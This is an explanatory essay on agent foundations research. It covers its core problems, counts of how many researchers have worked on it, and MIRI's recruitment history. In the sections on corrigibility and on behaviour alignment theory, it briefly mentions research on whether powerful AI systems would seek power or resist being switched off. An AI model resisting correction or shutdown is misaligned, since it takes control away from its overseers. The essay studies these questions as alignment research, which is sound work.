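# Researcher numbers and critical mass in agent foundations, compared with early logic and information theory

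## What agent foundations is and what critical mass means

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how they reason, decide and stay stable. An agent is anything that forms a picture of its surroundings and picks actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a chess program or some future AI system. Researchers do this work to help with AI alignment, the effort to make powerful AI systems reliably pursue goals that serve people. Very few people have ever worked on agent foundations, and some researchers blame the field's slow progress on these small numbers.

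The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, employed most of the agenda's early researchers until mid-2024. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the original list of problems. MIRI gave the agenda its name later, in a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), to distinguish it from a second agenda that MIRI was starting.

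Soares and Fallenstein explained their aim with a story about chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out every possible continuation as a tree and work backwards from the end. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers now had an ideal for their shortcuts to approximate. Agent foundations researchers want a similar ideal solution for intelligent action in general, but they do not have one yet. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, the independent researcher Alex Altair (2023) included this gap in his definition of the field, writing of the "(thus far lack of) formal foundations" for understanding powerful AI systems.

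### Two of its questions

Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on, as a player is outside a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world and can reason about itself.

In one example, a program designed only to maximize its money must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It has its own source code and a correct description of the world, in which it receives whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y", with x larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the program always takes the $5.

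The culprit is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". Suppose a proof of P exists. The program finds it and takes the $5. That makes P true: the half about the 5 is plainly right, and the half about the 10 is right because logicians count an if-statement with a false condition as true. So the program can prove that a proof of P would make P true. Löb's theorem, with □ for "it is provable that", reads

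$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

In words, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. So the proof exists, and the program finds it. The program turns down the $10 because it can prove the $10 is worthless to it. That proof works only because the program turns down the $10, and more computation does not help.

A closely related problem, the Löbian obstacle, affects any AI system that designs its own successor. Such a system might try to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons the same way, and that the successor is therefore sound. In formal logic, this argument leads to a contradiction.

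The other question is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. For example, someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π should give about a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory forbids this. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, avoided this problem by treating beliefs as market prices. A reasoner who believes a statement at 50% is willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only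 a limited loss.

The reasoner has to behave well because traders could otherwise take its money. If the price of a statement swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so the price must settle. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30%, a trader could profit by selling those shares for digit after digit, so the price must approach 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues listed twelve properties that a good reasoner should have, designed their criterion to guarantee two of them, and found that the other ten followed. They also proved that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion.

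### What the field has produced and what it has not

The field's two clearest technical successes are logical induction, which MIRI researchers first presented at full length in *Logical Induction* (2016), and reflective oracles. Two programs that have each other's source code cannot both predict each other by simulation, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical box that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the same box. When the probability is exactly p, the box may answer at random. A program that queries the box about its own output and then does the opposite no longer causes a paradox, because the box answers yes half the time. Players who use such a box end up in a Nash equilibrium,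 the standard game-theory solution in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

Functional decision theory is more of a proposal. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) advised an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Their simplest case is a game between two perfect psychological twins. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent that considers only the causal effects of its own act will defect. Its twin will do the same, so each gets $1,000. An agent that follows functional decision theory cooperates because it recognizes that the twins will decide alike. But Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for working out which other facts depend on the output of a decision procedure,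 which is a large gap in the theory.

*Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, sorts problems into four groups: how an agent inside the world should choose, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can build a successor it can trust, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it. Most of the problems on the 2014 list reappear there, still open. Researchers had no satisfactory account of what would have happened if a deterministic program had acted differently. The results on trusting a smarter successor covered only limited kinds of agent. No one had formalised corrigibility, which an agent has if it lets its operators correct it or switch it off.

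In his 2016 review of MIRI's work in 2015, Malo Bourgon reported more progress than expected on logical uncertainty and on how an embedded agent should learn, about as much as expected on decision theory, and less than expected on corrigibility. Work has continued since. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proves that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reflect on itself, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the theory of reflective oracles to players who know neither the game nor their opponents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, a team largely at Google, called the same construction a "landmark" and used it to design idealised agents that predict their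 own actions along with everything else.

The field has theorems, but it lacks an agreed definition of an agent and a body of theory from which an engineer could argue that a particular AI system will behave safely. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that he and his colleagues were still working out which mathematical objects to study. Progress has been slow in that, more than a decade after the 2014 agenda, researchers have partial or idealised answers to some of its problems but no foundation like the one Shannon gave computer chess.

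### Units for counting researchers

A headcount is the number of people who work in a field, whatever their hours. One full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job. A researcher-year is one full-time researcher working for one year, so ten full-time researchers working for three years add up to thirty researcher-years.

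Headcount and researcher-years can differ widely, as they did at MIRI in 2015. Its research staff grew from three to six that year. According to Bourgon, four full-time researchers joined, in March, August, September and December, while Nate Soares moved from research into management. Their months add up to a little under four researcher-years for the staff as a whole, plus Soares's research time before he moved. Six associates at other institutions also worked for MIRI part-time, and it took on three interns, which brings the total number of people involved to sixteen. Comparing one field's headcount with another's researcher-years could therefore introduce an error of a factor of four.

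The size of the field also depends on how broadly it is defined. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (2023), a dialogue among researchers, the participants used "agent foundations" to mean something broader than what they called "old-school MIRI-type" work, which draws on logic and decision theory.

### Three kinds of critical mass

In nuclear physics, critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can keep a chain reaction going. When applied to research, the phrase has at least three meanings, and a field can have critical mass in one sense without having it in the others.

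Critical mass sometimes means a productivity threshold, a group size at which output per person rises. Ten researchers in one place may each achieve more than they would alone, since they share seminars, students and half-formed ideas. If every group in a field were below the threshold, results per researcher-year would be low, and would rise once a group grew large enough. Total output can't show whether a threshold exists, because even without one, twice as many people would be expected to write twice as many papers. And if larger groups do produce more per person, that may be because successful groups attract recruits.

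The replacement threshold is the recruitment rate at which a field makes up for those who leave. If a field has twenty researchers who stay for five years on average, it loses four a year and needs four newcomers a year to stay the same size. If fewer arrive, the field shrinks, nobody continues the departing researchers' work, and beginners have fewer experienced people to learn from. A field with one main employer can appear stable for years, then shrink within months when that employer changes course.

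A field also has a checking threshold, which it passes when enough people work on the same problem to check and build on each other's work. A handful can be enough. Total headcount is a poor guide, because five people working on one problem can understand each other's proofs better than twenty people working on twenty problems. Below the threshold, mistakes survive for years, nobody extends published papers, and a line of research ends when its author stops working on it. MIRI seems to have passed this threshold on a few problems in 2015. Bourgon described how Scott Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about proofs and counterfactuals, the group revised it, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both versions were false. Jan Leike, who was not on MIRI's staff, soon applied reflective oracles to a long-standing problem in game theory.

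### The shortage explanation and its rivals

According to the shortage explanation, agent foundations progressed slowly because too few people worked on it. This is testable only if it means that with, say, five times as many people of similar ability working on the same questions over the same years, the field would have solved markedly more of them. It predicts that young theoretical fields which moved quickly had far more researcher-years behind their main results. Altair closed his 2025 post in this spirit, hoping that as many researchers as once worked in nuclear physics or cosmology might together understand agents well enough. A participant in Gietelink Oldenziel and Ammann's dialogue wanted large numbers for a different reason, which was that they expected only a small fraction of researchers to find anything fundamental. On that view, extra people should spread out to raise the chance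 that one of them succeeds, whereas the checking threshold is a reason for them to concentrate on the same work.

Perhaps the problems are very hard. If so, strong outsiders with more time and better resources should get stuck in the same places. The history of logical uncertainty fits this explanation. Garrabrant and colleagues traced its study back to Bernoulli and Boole, and named several twentieth-century philosophers and statisticians who had seen the difficulty without resolving it. But five people at a small nonprofit then made substantial progress on it, which neither hardness nor a shortage of researchers easily explains. The two explanations also overlap, since a hard problem may just be one that takes many researcher-years. They differ only on how much more progress an affordable increase in staff would have produced.

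If the direction is wrong, more researchers would have produced more theorems without improving our understanding of how real AI systems behave. Altair wrote that he could hardly think how experiments would be relevant to his work, because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet. A commenter objected in a long reply to his post that humans and current AI models do exist, that a theory of agency ought to apply to them, and that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use. The Google paper counts somewhat against this explanation, because people who build AI for a living found the older results worth extending. But the paper is also theoretical, so the objection stands for now.

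Research can also need serial time, which extra people cannot shorten because each step depends on the last. In that case, doubling the staff should leave the time between dependent results about the same. Bourgon suggested that corrigibility may have stalled in 2015 because it required prior progress on logical uncertainty. Logical induction has a similar history. MIRI's researchers first split the problem of logical uncertainty into two halves and found a separate algorithm for each, and only then could they look for a single method that handled both.

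Another possible explanation is that the people lacked the right skills. If so, results per researcher-year should depend heavily on training, and a few well-prepared newcomers should produce more than a larger number of enthusiasts. Altair estimated in 2023 that his own mathematics was at the level of someone about halfway through the first semester of graduate school, but one researcher's self-assessment is weak evidence about a whole field. The work of Meulemans and colleagues is hard to attribute to skill alone, because the team included Marcus Hutter, who devised the best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, but also had thirteen members, more than twice MIRI's research staff at the end of 2015.

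## How many people have worked on agent foundations

Estimates of the field's present size range from eight full-time researchers to a few dozen, mostly because people disagree about who counts. The lowest figure is in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which categorises the organisations he could find that do technical AI safety work and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. He found four that do agent foundations: MIRI with 10 FTEs, Dovetail Research with 5, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. Together they account for 18 of the 629 FTEs in his table, or 2.9%.

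MIRI's ten no longer belong in a count of the current field, because MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. MIRI also appears in McAleese's separate list of non-technical organisations, with five people doing advocacy. Excluding all closed groups, agent foundations has 8 of 604 active FTEs, or 1.3%. Totals of 645 and 620 also circulate, but they date from before McAleese removed a duplicate entry for another organisation. The correction hardly changes the percentages.

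Eight people would make one university research group. McAleese gave the same number for computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's group. Nine organisations in McAleese's table each have more safety researchers than all four agent foundations groups had combined, including MIRI's ten.

### Who is missing from the table

For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. An error of two people matters much more for a group of five than for a group of forty, and his figure for Dovetail may be too high. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an annual survey of the field, at first put Dovetail at 1 to 10 FTEs. Alex Altair, who founded the group, replied in the comments that he would call it 2, averaged over the year, and named five people, himself included. McAleese's 5 for the following year may reflect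 growth, or it may be a headcount. If it is a headcount, and five people still amounted to two FTEs, the active field would come to 5 FTEs instead of 8.

McAleese's table is also unreliable for past years. His model put the whole of technical AI safety at about 50 FTEs in 2015, but a commenter who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his number was too high. He had given each organisation its current size in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind was listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. The same method gives MIRI ten agent foundations researchers in 2015, when its entire research staff never exceeded six.

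Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up between his first count, in 2022, and his second. The commenter suspected that McAleese kept finding people who had already been in the field for years, and that if so, the true 2025 total was probably 50 to 100% higher than his count. McAleese attributed the rise partly to including more organisations, which fits that suspicion, and partly to a change in his model, which is unrelated to missing people. A correction of that size would raise the number of agent foundations researchers from 8 to between 12 and 16.

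The count for agent foundations may need a bigger correction than the counts for most of AI safety, because so many of its researchers belong to no organisation. McAleese's 2025 table lists two individuals, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, but neither under agent foundations. It has no row for John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work together on how minds form concepts, or for the people who left MIRI when its team closed. In 2022 McAleese covered this gap by looking up everyone who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. He added about 80 independents, academics and trainees, which brought his total to about 300. The 2025 table has no such row. If the share of agent foundations researchers working outside organisations matches that 2022 share, the count rises from 8 to 11.

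Academics are harder to count. A philosopher who writes about how to choose well when someone else can predict the choice is working on an agent foundations problem, but won't turn up in a search for AI safety organisations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a lab in Berkeley, told McAleese that his count was really of people at AI safety organisations, and that many academics work on safety without using the label. The researcher also thought some of the numbers for the listed organisations were too low. McAleese had given the lab 10 technical FTEs, but it had about 18.

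The list may also be out of date. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes a job offer to do agent foundations research at Resolution, formerly Sequent, which later withdrew the offer for reasons unrelated to the research. Resolution isn't in the 2025 table under either name. One job offer doesn't show how many people Resolution employs on the subject, but a new employer could noticeably change a total of eight.

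The counts are flawed, but they leave little doubt that agent foundations has become a much smaller part of AI safety. If at most 30 people were working on existential risk from AI in 2015, MIRI's research staff, at about four researcher-years, made up roughly an eighth of the field or more. Ten years later the share was 1.3% by McAleese's figures, and it would still be under 3% if he had missed half of the agent foundations researchers and nobody else. The share fell because the rest of AI safety grew, by about 21% a year he estimates, and not because the number of people working on agent foundations collapsed.

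### Counting by research agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year of papers and blog posts by research agenda instead of by employer, so it includes people who work alone. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The entry for agent foundations lists eight people and gives no FTE figure.

This count of eight matches McAleese's by coincidence. Five of the names are the Dovetail researchers Altair had listed a year earlier. The other three are Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who both used to work with MIRI, and Thane Ruthenis, and none of them belongs to a group McAleese counted as active in agent foundations. He counted CORAL and Orthogonal, whose researchers are absent from Arb's entry. The list of eight isn't meant to be complete. Cole Wyeth, for example, is not on it, though he wrote or co-wrote four of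 the ten papers and posts the reviewers listed for the agenda.

Much of what the 2014 agenda covered now has its own entry elsewhere in the review. The table lists the closest entries. Several researchers appear more than once, so the last column counts only people not named in an earlier row.

| Agenda | Arb Research's estimate of FTEs | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | none | 8 |
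| Tiling agents | 1–10 | 0 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 4 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 1–10 | 4 |
| Other corrigibility | 1–10 | 1 |

Research on tiling agents concerns how an agent can create successors it can trust. In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy is trying to build a mathematical theory of agents, human and artificial, that also defines what it means for two of them to be aligned. Wentworth and Lorell study concepts in their work on natural abstractions. Researchers in behaviour alignment theory use formal models to predict what powerful AI systems would do, such as whether they would seek power or resist being switched off.

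The estimates add up to between 7 and 43 FTEs, not counting the first row. Neither end is very believable. The reviewers gave tiling agents 1 to 10 FTEs but named only one researcher, Demski, who is also listed under agent foundations. Wentworth and Lorell are listed under both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. "1–10" seems to be shorthand for a small group, as it was for Dovetail in 2024, when the actual number turned out to be 2. The names are more informative. The six entries list twenty names, and some of those people surely spend only part of their time on these subjects.

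The review also gives a rough check on the field's share of AI safety. Of its roughly 800 links to papers and posts, 10 are under agent foundations. That is 1.3%, the same as McAleese's figure for its share of active staff. All six entries together have 49 links, or about 6%. Links are a crude measure, since a long proof and a short blog post each count once. Early conceptual work is also often hard to write up as a paper, and the reviewers admit that the links mostly capture work for which this is already easy.

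McAleese's total for all of AI safety may be too small as well. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 FTEs were, "in some sense", working on training existing models to behave better, most of them at AI companies. McAleese's total includes only 15 safety researchers at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. If all those trainers count as safety researchers, the total nearly doubles and agent foundations' share falls below 1%.

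### About four people for ten years

Neither count gives much information about the field's first decade. The most useful figure for those years comes from Scott Garrabrant, a central member of MIRI's agent foundations group from 2017, who said in late 2021 that MIRI had averaged about four agent foundations researchers over the previous decade. He was arguing online with Wentworth, who gave his own research plan a better than even chance of solving alignment in time. Wentworth did not think MIRI's slow progress counted heavily against him, because he believed MIRI had mostly asked how to build an AI system with certain safe properties when it should have asked what agents are in general. Garrabrant replied that the two programmes were closer than Wentworth thought, but agreed that MIRI's record was limited evidence because the group had been so small.

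This ten-year average is a recollection, given in passing, from someone who was there for much of the time. It agrees well with MIRI's total of a little under four researcher-years in 2015, near the middle of the decade, but a single year can't confirm it.

Garrabrant counted only researchers who were public enough for outsiders to judge their progress. MIRI's total research staff would be the wrong number to use, because MIRI also ran a machine learning agenda and, for some years, did a good deal of research that it did not publish. Some of that unpublished work may have been agent foundations, in which case his count of four is too low as a measure of effort. It is still the right number for measuring published progress per researcher-year, since outsiders could not build on results they never saw.

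Because people came and went, the total number who have worked on agent foundations is a good deal larger than the average of four or the figure for any single year. Garrabrant divided MIRI's history into three periods, 2001 to 2013, 2014 to 2016, and 2017 onwards, and recalled that almost everyone changed from one period to the next. Arb Research's six entries for 2025 list twenty people, only a few of whom were among the sixteen involved in MIRI's research ten years earlier. Those two years alone account for about thirty people, and others must have come and gone in between.

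Even the four are open to dispute. If Wentworth was right about what MIRI had been studying, much of its work was not about agency in general and should count for less. Garrabrant suggested that Wentworth should learn at least as much from MIRI's lack of progress as he would if MIRI had pursued Wentworth's programme for half as long. By that rough estimate, 40 researcher-years at MIRI count as at least 20 on Wentworth's questions.

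### Researcher-years to the end of 2026

Four people working for ten years make 40 researcher-years. Extending that figure to the end of 2026 and to people outside MIRI requires several assumptions, some little better than guesses. These assumptions cover only human researchers.

On a narrow definition, the field consists of MIRI's agent foundations researchers and the people who carried on their agenda after 2024. Take Garrabrant's decade to be 2012 to 2021, and suppose that the average of four held until the team closed in the middle of 2024. Those two and a half years add 10 researcher-years. For the remaining two and a half, suppose that three people worked full time on MIRI's old problems. Demski, Eisenstat and Wyeth all published related work in 2025, so three seems reasonable. That adds 7.5, and the narrow total is

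$$4 \times 10 + 4 \times 2.5 + 3 \times 2.5 = 57.5$$

The total depends most on the average number of researchers assumed for MIRI. Assuming three instead of four up to mid-2024 lowers the total to 45, and assuming six raises it to 82.5. Applying McAleese's figure of ten to every year would give 132.5, so projecting a recent staff number backwards can be badly misleading. The starting date matters less, since one person working full time from 2001 to 2011 would add 11.

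A middle definition takes in everyone who studies agency for the sake of alignment, whoever pays them. It adds 80.5 researcher-years:

| Who | FTEs | Years | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow total | | 2012–2026 | 57.5 |
| MIRI's part-time associates and interns | 2 | 2012–2021 | 20 |
| CORAL | 2 | 2017–2026 | 20 |
| Dovetail | 1, 1, 2, 5, 5 | 2022–2026 | 14 |
| Orthogonal | 1 | 2023–2026 | 4 |
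| Natural abstractions and corrigibility | 4.5 | 2022–2026 | 22.5 |
| Middle total | | | 138 |

The figure for associates and interns is based on 2015, when there were six associates and three interns. The estimate assumes that year was typical, that each associate worked one day a week, and that each intern stayed three months, which gives about 2 FTEs. For CORAL and Orthogonal, the table uses McAleese's numbers for every year since they were founded. This repeats his error of assuming a constant size, but the groups are too small for it to affect the total much. For Dovetail, the table uses Altair's figure of 2 for 2024 and McAleese's 5 for later years, and the 1 for each earlier year is a guess. The last row covers the nine people whom Arb Research named under natural abstractions and the two corrigibility entries and who are not in any other row, each counted as half an FTE.

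These assumptions imply that about 15.5 FTEs work in the field now. McAleese's count would give 12 to 16 after the correction his commenter proposed, so the two approaches roughly agree. The last row is the weakest because Arb Research's estimates for the three agendas range from 3 to 30 FTEs in total. If those limits applied for five years, the middle total would be between about 130 and 265. The upper limit would require far more people than the reviewers could name, but a dozen unlisted researchers would still noticeably change the total.

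The broad definition adds work on the same questions by people who would not call it agent foundations, some of whom are still motivated by AI safety. Under the heading "understanding agency", *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists work on causal incentives (using a diagram of causes and effects to work out what an AI system has reason to do), on agents made up of smaller agents, and on the boundaries between an agent and its surroundings. Arb Research estimated that 10 FTEs work on the game theory of many interacting AI systems. If such neighbouring work grows steadily from nothing at the start of 2015 to 20 FTEs at the end of 2026, it averages 10 FTEs over twelve years, which adds 120 researcher-years.

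Neither McAleese nor Arb Research counted academics who work on decision theory or on mathematical models of ideal agents, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI. If there were 100 of them in the world, each with half their time free for research, they would add 50 researcher-years every year, or 750 from 2012 to 2026, which is more than five times the middle total.

It is unclear how much of this work should count. Much of academic decision theory concerns human choices, or puzzles that matter little for AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares built functional decision theory in answer to that literature, and Hutter's model underlies some of the field's latest results. In an online debate about academia's contribution to AI safety, one participant could not say whether never having heard of risks from AI would make someone's work on embedded agency 10% or 98% less useful. Those discounts would reduce 750 researcher-years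 to 675 and 15 respectively.

If a quarter of the academic work counts, it adds 187.5 researcher-years and the broad total is about 445. The total is 273 with the harshest discount on academic work and 933 with the mildest, a difference of 660. No other assumption changes the total nearly as much. Doubling MIRI's average staff adds 50 researcher-years, and taking the top of Arb Research's ranges adds about 130. The guess of 100 academics is also uncertain, and doubling it would add another 187.5 researcher-years if a quarter of their work counts.

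The starting date hardly affects the narrow total, but it becomes a serious problem once academics are included. If a philosopher's work on rational choice in 2015 counts, similar work from 1975 should presumably count too, because later researchers could read it and build on it. The same reasoning would extend the count back to Bernoulli's and Boole's work on logical uncertainty, making agent foundations centuries old and its researcher-years too many to add up.

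For the shortage explanation, the narrow and middle totals are more useful because they measure effort aimed at the field's own problems. About 60 researcher-years equals three years of work by a department of twenty, and about 140 equals seven years. These totals alone don't show whether that is too little. One of McAleese's commenters listed projects to compare with AI safety as a whole, and they ranged from the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 FTEs, to the law of universal gravitation, with one. A fair comparison with early logic also needs the same counting rule for both fields. If every mathematician who published on logic counts as an early logician, academic decision theorists belong in the agent foundations total. The narrow or middle total is the right comparison if the count of logicians includes only those who spent most of their time on the foundations of logic.

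## How MIRI recruited and trained researchers

No university offered a degree in agent foundations, so MIRI had to find people trained in other fields and interest them in its problems. A newcomer might start by reading and posting online, then attend a workshop, spend part of a summer on a fellows programme, work part-time as a paid associate and finally take a full-time post. Few people went through every stage, and some took much longer than others.

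Scott Garrabrant completed nearly all of MIRI's recruitment path in 2015. He attended a MIRI workshop and the fellows programme while finishing a mathematics doctorate at UCLA, posted results online steadily, became an associate and joined the staff in December. Abram Demski took longer. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), a funding request on the grants website Manifund, he dated his first MIRI workshop to 2012. He was an associate by 2015, and MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced that he had accepted a research fellowship, to begin after he finished his PhD. He worked there full time from 2017.

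The online stage became more organised in 2015, when MIRI launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts there that year, and outsiders could show their ability before MIRI paid them. Associates had mostly been unpaid, but after a successful summer fundraiser MIRI began paying them to spend a significant part of their time on its research. Malo Bourgon named seven people who made significant contributions as associates that year. Two of them, Garrabrant and Demski, had full-time positions by 2017.

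### What the 2015 events produced

MIRI held six workshops in the summer of 2015 and sponsored the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week course run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. It also ran six research retreats and sponsored 36 MIRIx events, which local groups organised. Its research team doubled to six that year.

Bourgon credited the seven summer events with leading directly to two job offers, one to Garrabrant and one to Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer. Only Garrabrant had joined by the end of the year. Bárász postponed his start until 2016 and had not yet joined when Bourgon wrote the review that year.

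Even a count of two offers may overstate the events' effect on hiring. According to MIRI's August 2015 announcement of its new staff, Bárász had attended its earliest workshops and was the lead author of a paper on how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate, so MIRI already knew him well. The year's other three hires owed little to the summer programme. Patrick LaVictoire started in March, before it began. Jessica Taylor had worked with MIRI in her spare time for months, and Andrew Critch had co-founded CFAR.

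The yield per participant is harder to work out. The organisers planned to run the fellows programme only if they found at least 14 good participants, and it went ahead. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports that one participant became a full-time MIRI researcher and two became part-time ones. If 14 people attended, 7% took full-time posts and 21% took posts of any kind. The percentages are lower if more attended. By the replacement threshold calculation, one full-time recruit a year is enough to maintain a team of five whose members stay for five years, but not to expand it.

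No such estimate is possible for the workshops and the MIRIx events because Bourgon gave no attendance figures. Adding up attendance would also count some people, such as Garrabrant, several times. Bourgon's review leaves out how many people applied, how many turned MIRI down, and how many would have worked there without attending anything.

MIRI's hiring was partly limited by money. Soares (2015) told donors in July that MIRI would soon be unable to hire more researchers without more funding, and that with $500,000 it could expand to ten core researchers over the course of the year. Donors gave about $632,000, but MIRI ended 2015 with six researchers, and its later figures imply about eleven at the end of 2017. Finding the right people therefore probably took longer than raising the money.

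### Attendance in other years

The figures for later programmes are also incomplete. The 2016 fellows programme had 14 participants. That summer MIRI also held a 22-day colloquium with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Over 50 people from 25 institutions attended, with about 15 there on a typical day. The colloquium was mainly for established AI scientists to share their work, so few of them were likely recruits.

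In February 2018, MIRI and CFAR started a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). Each workshop lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all expenses. About half of the material was on reasoning and half on AI alignment. Most participants were programmers, with some mathematicians and physicists. CFAR (2019) reported that MIRI had hired six participants by the end of 2019.

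| Programme | Length | Participants | Joined MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows programme, 2015 | 3 weeks | probably 14 or more | 1 full-time, 2 part-time |
| Fellows programme, 2016 | 16 days | 14 | no figure |
| Colloquium, 2016 | 22 days | over 50 | no figure |
| AIRCS, 2018–2019 | 4.5 days each | no total | 6 |

The AIRCS workshops produced six MIRI hires, fewer than one per workshop, since MIRI ran eight in 2019 alone. If 20 people attended each of those eight, the hires would be under 4% of participants, and including the 2018 workshops would lower that share further. MIRI used the workshops partly to get to know candidates, so a low percentage doesn't mean they failed. In *AIRCS Workshop: How I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, the logician Arthur Milchior wrote that he could not discuss his time at the workshop separately from his unsuccessful internship application because the two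 were so closely connected.

CFAR counted 12 participants who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, some at MIRI and some at other organisations, and thought the workshops had played a real part in 9 of those cases. CFAR's *August Newsletter* counted only new full-time jobs, of which there were 8. Roughly half of the people who took them said the workshops had played a substantial role.

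CFAR also started with people who already had jobs and checked whether workshops had played a part in their careers. Of 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI and four other organisations, 38 had attended some kind of workshop, and workshops had helped bring about at least 15 of these careers. Attendance alone doesn't show that a workshop led to a career, because people who are already interested in a subject tend to go to workshops about it. CFAR admitted that neither its staff nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshops. It had also seen effects take a couple of years to appear, so a count at the end of 2019 would miss some people who changed careers later.

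### What a few weeks could teach

Participants in the 2016 fellows programme ranged from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. They spent five days on MIRI's own problems, two in what MIRI called a crash course on its research agenda and three working together on research problems. They spent another four days at a CFAR retreat and three on forecasting practice, conversations with MIRI researchers and planning later work.

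A doctoral student usually spends several years on one topic under a supervisor, learns the surrounding literature, and writes a thesis that outside examiners have to accept. The fellows had no time for any of this. They could leave with a good idea of which problems were open, but without having finished a piece of research or spent a year stuck on a problem.

MIRI partly got round this by hiring people who had already done a doctorate. Three of its four hires in 2015 had, or were about to have, a PhD in mathematics: LaVictoire and Critch from Berkeley, and Garrabrant from UCLA. Taylor had a master's degree in computer science from Stanford. The short programmes only had to introduce these people to a new subject, not teach them research, though the change of subject was still considerable. Critch had applied algebraic geometry to machine learning models, and Garrabrant had used theoretical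 computer science to count combinatorial objects.

Hardly any senior people existed in the subject for MIRI's researchers to learn from, which is a more plausible explanation for their slow progress in these years than a general lack of mathematical training. Outsiders also struggled to judge the work. When Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, considered a grant to MIRI, its staff assessed the research mainly by reviewing individual papers in detail. MIRI sent five results it thought particularly noteworthy for these reviews.

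### The engineering push of 2017 to 2020

Agent foundations was MIRI's main research focus from 2013 until 2017, when its leaders shifted most of their effort to new projects that involved a lot of engineering. They hoped to find a way to build advanced AI that people could align from the start, without relying on gradient descent, the training method behind modern machine learning. They kept most of this work secret.

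Recruitment followed the new projects. *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* reported that MIRI had added eight research staff in two years and that a ninth, due in February 2020, would bring the total to 20. Much of its work was now in the programming language Haskell, and most of its hires and job trials came from the AIRCS workshops. The four newest recruits were two software engineers, a data scientist with a degree in physics and philosophy, and a mathematics undergraduate about to graduate. CHAI (2018) had listed one of the engineers, Evan Hubinger, among seven MIRI participants at a workshop for research interns the year before.

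Most of the growth from 11 to 20 was therefore outside agent foundations, which is consistent with Garrabrant's recollection of about four researchers on average. MIRI still looked for mathematicians through its fellows programme, and CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) advertised its fifth year, but the programme was no longer the main way into MIRI.

Demski came to believe that secrecy slowed research significantly, because secret work gets less feedback than public work. He acknowledged that some at MIRI disagreed. If he was right, secrecy also made the checking threshold harder to reach.

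The new projects did not work out. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. One problem, they thought, was that the work was moving too slowly to be ready before very powerful AI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the projects and others turned to something new.

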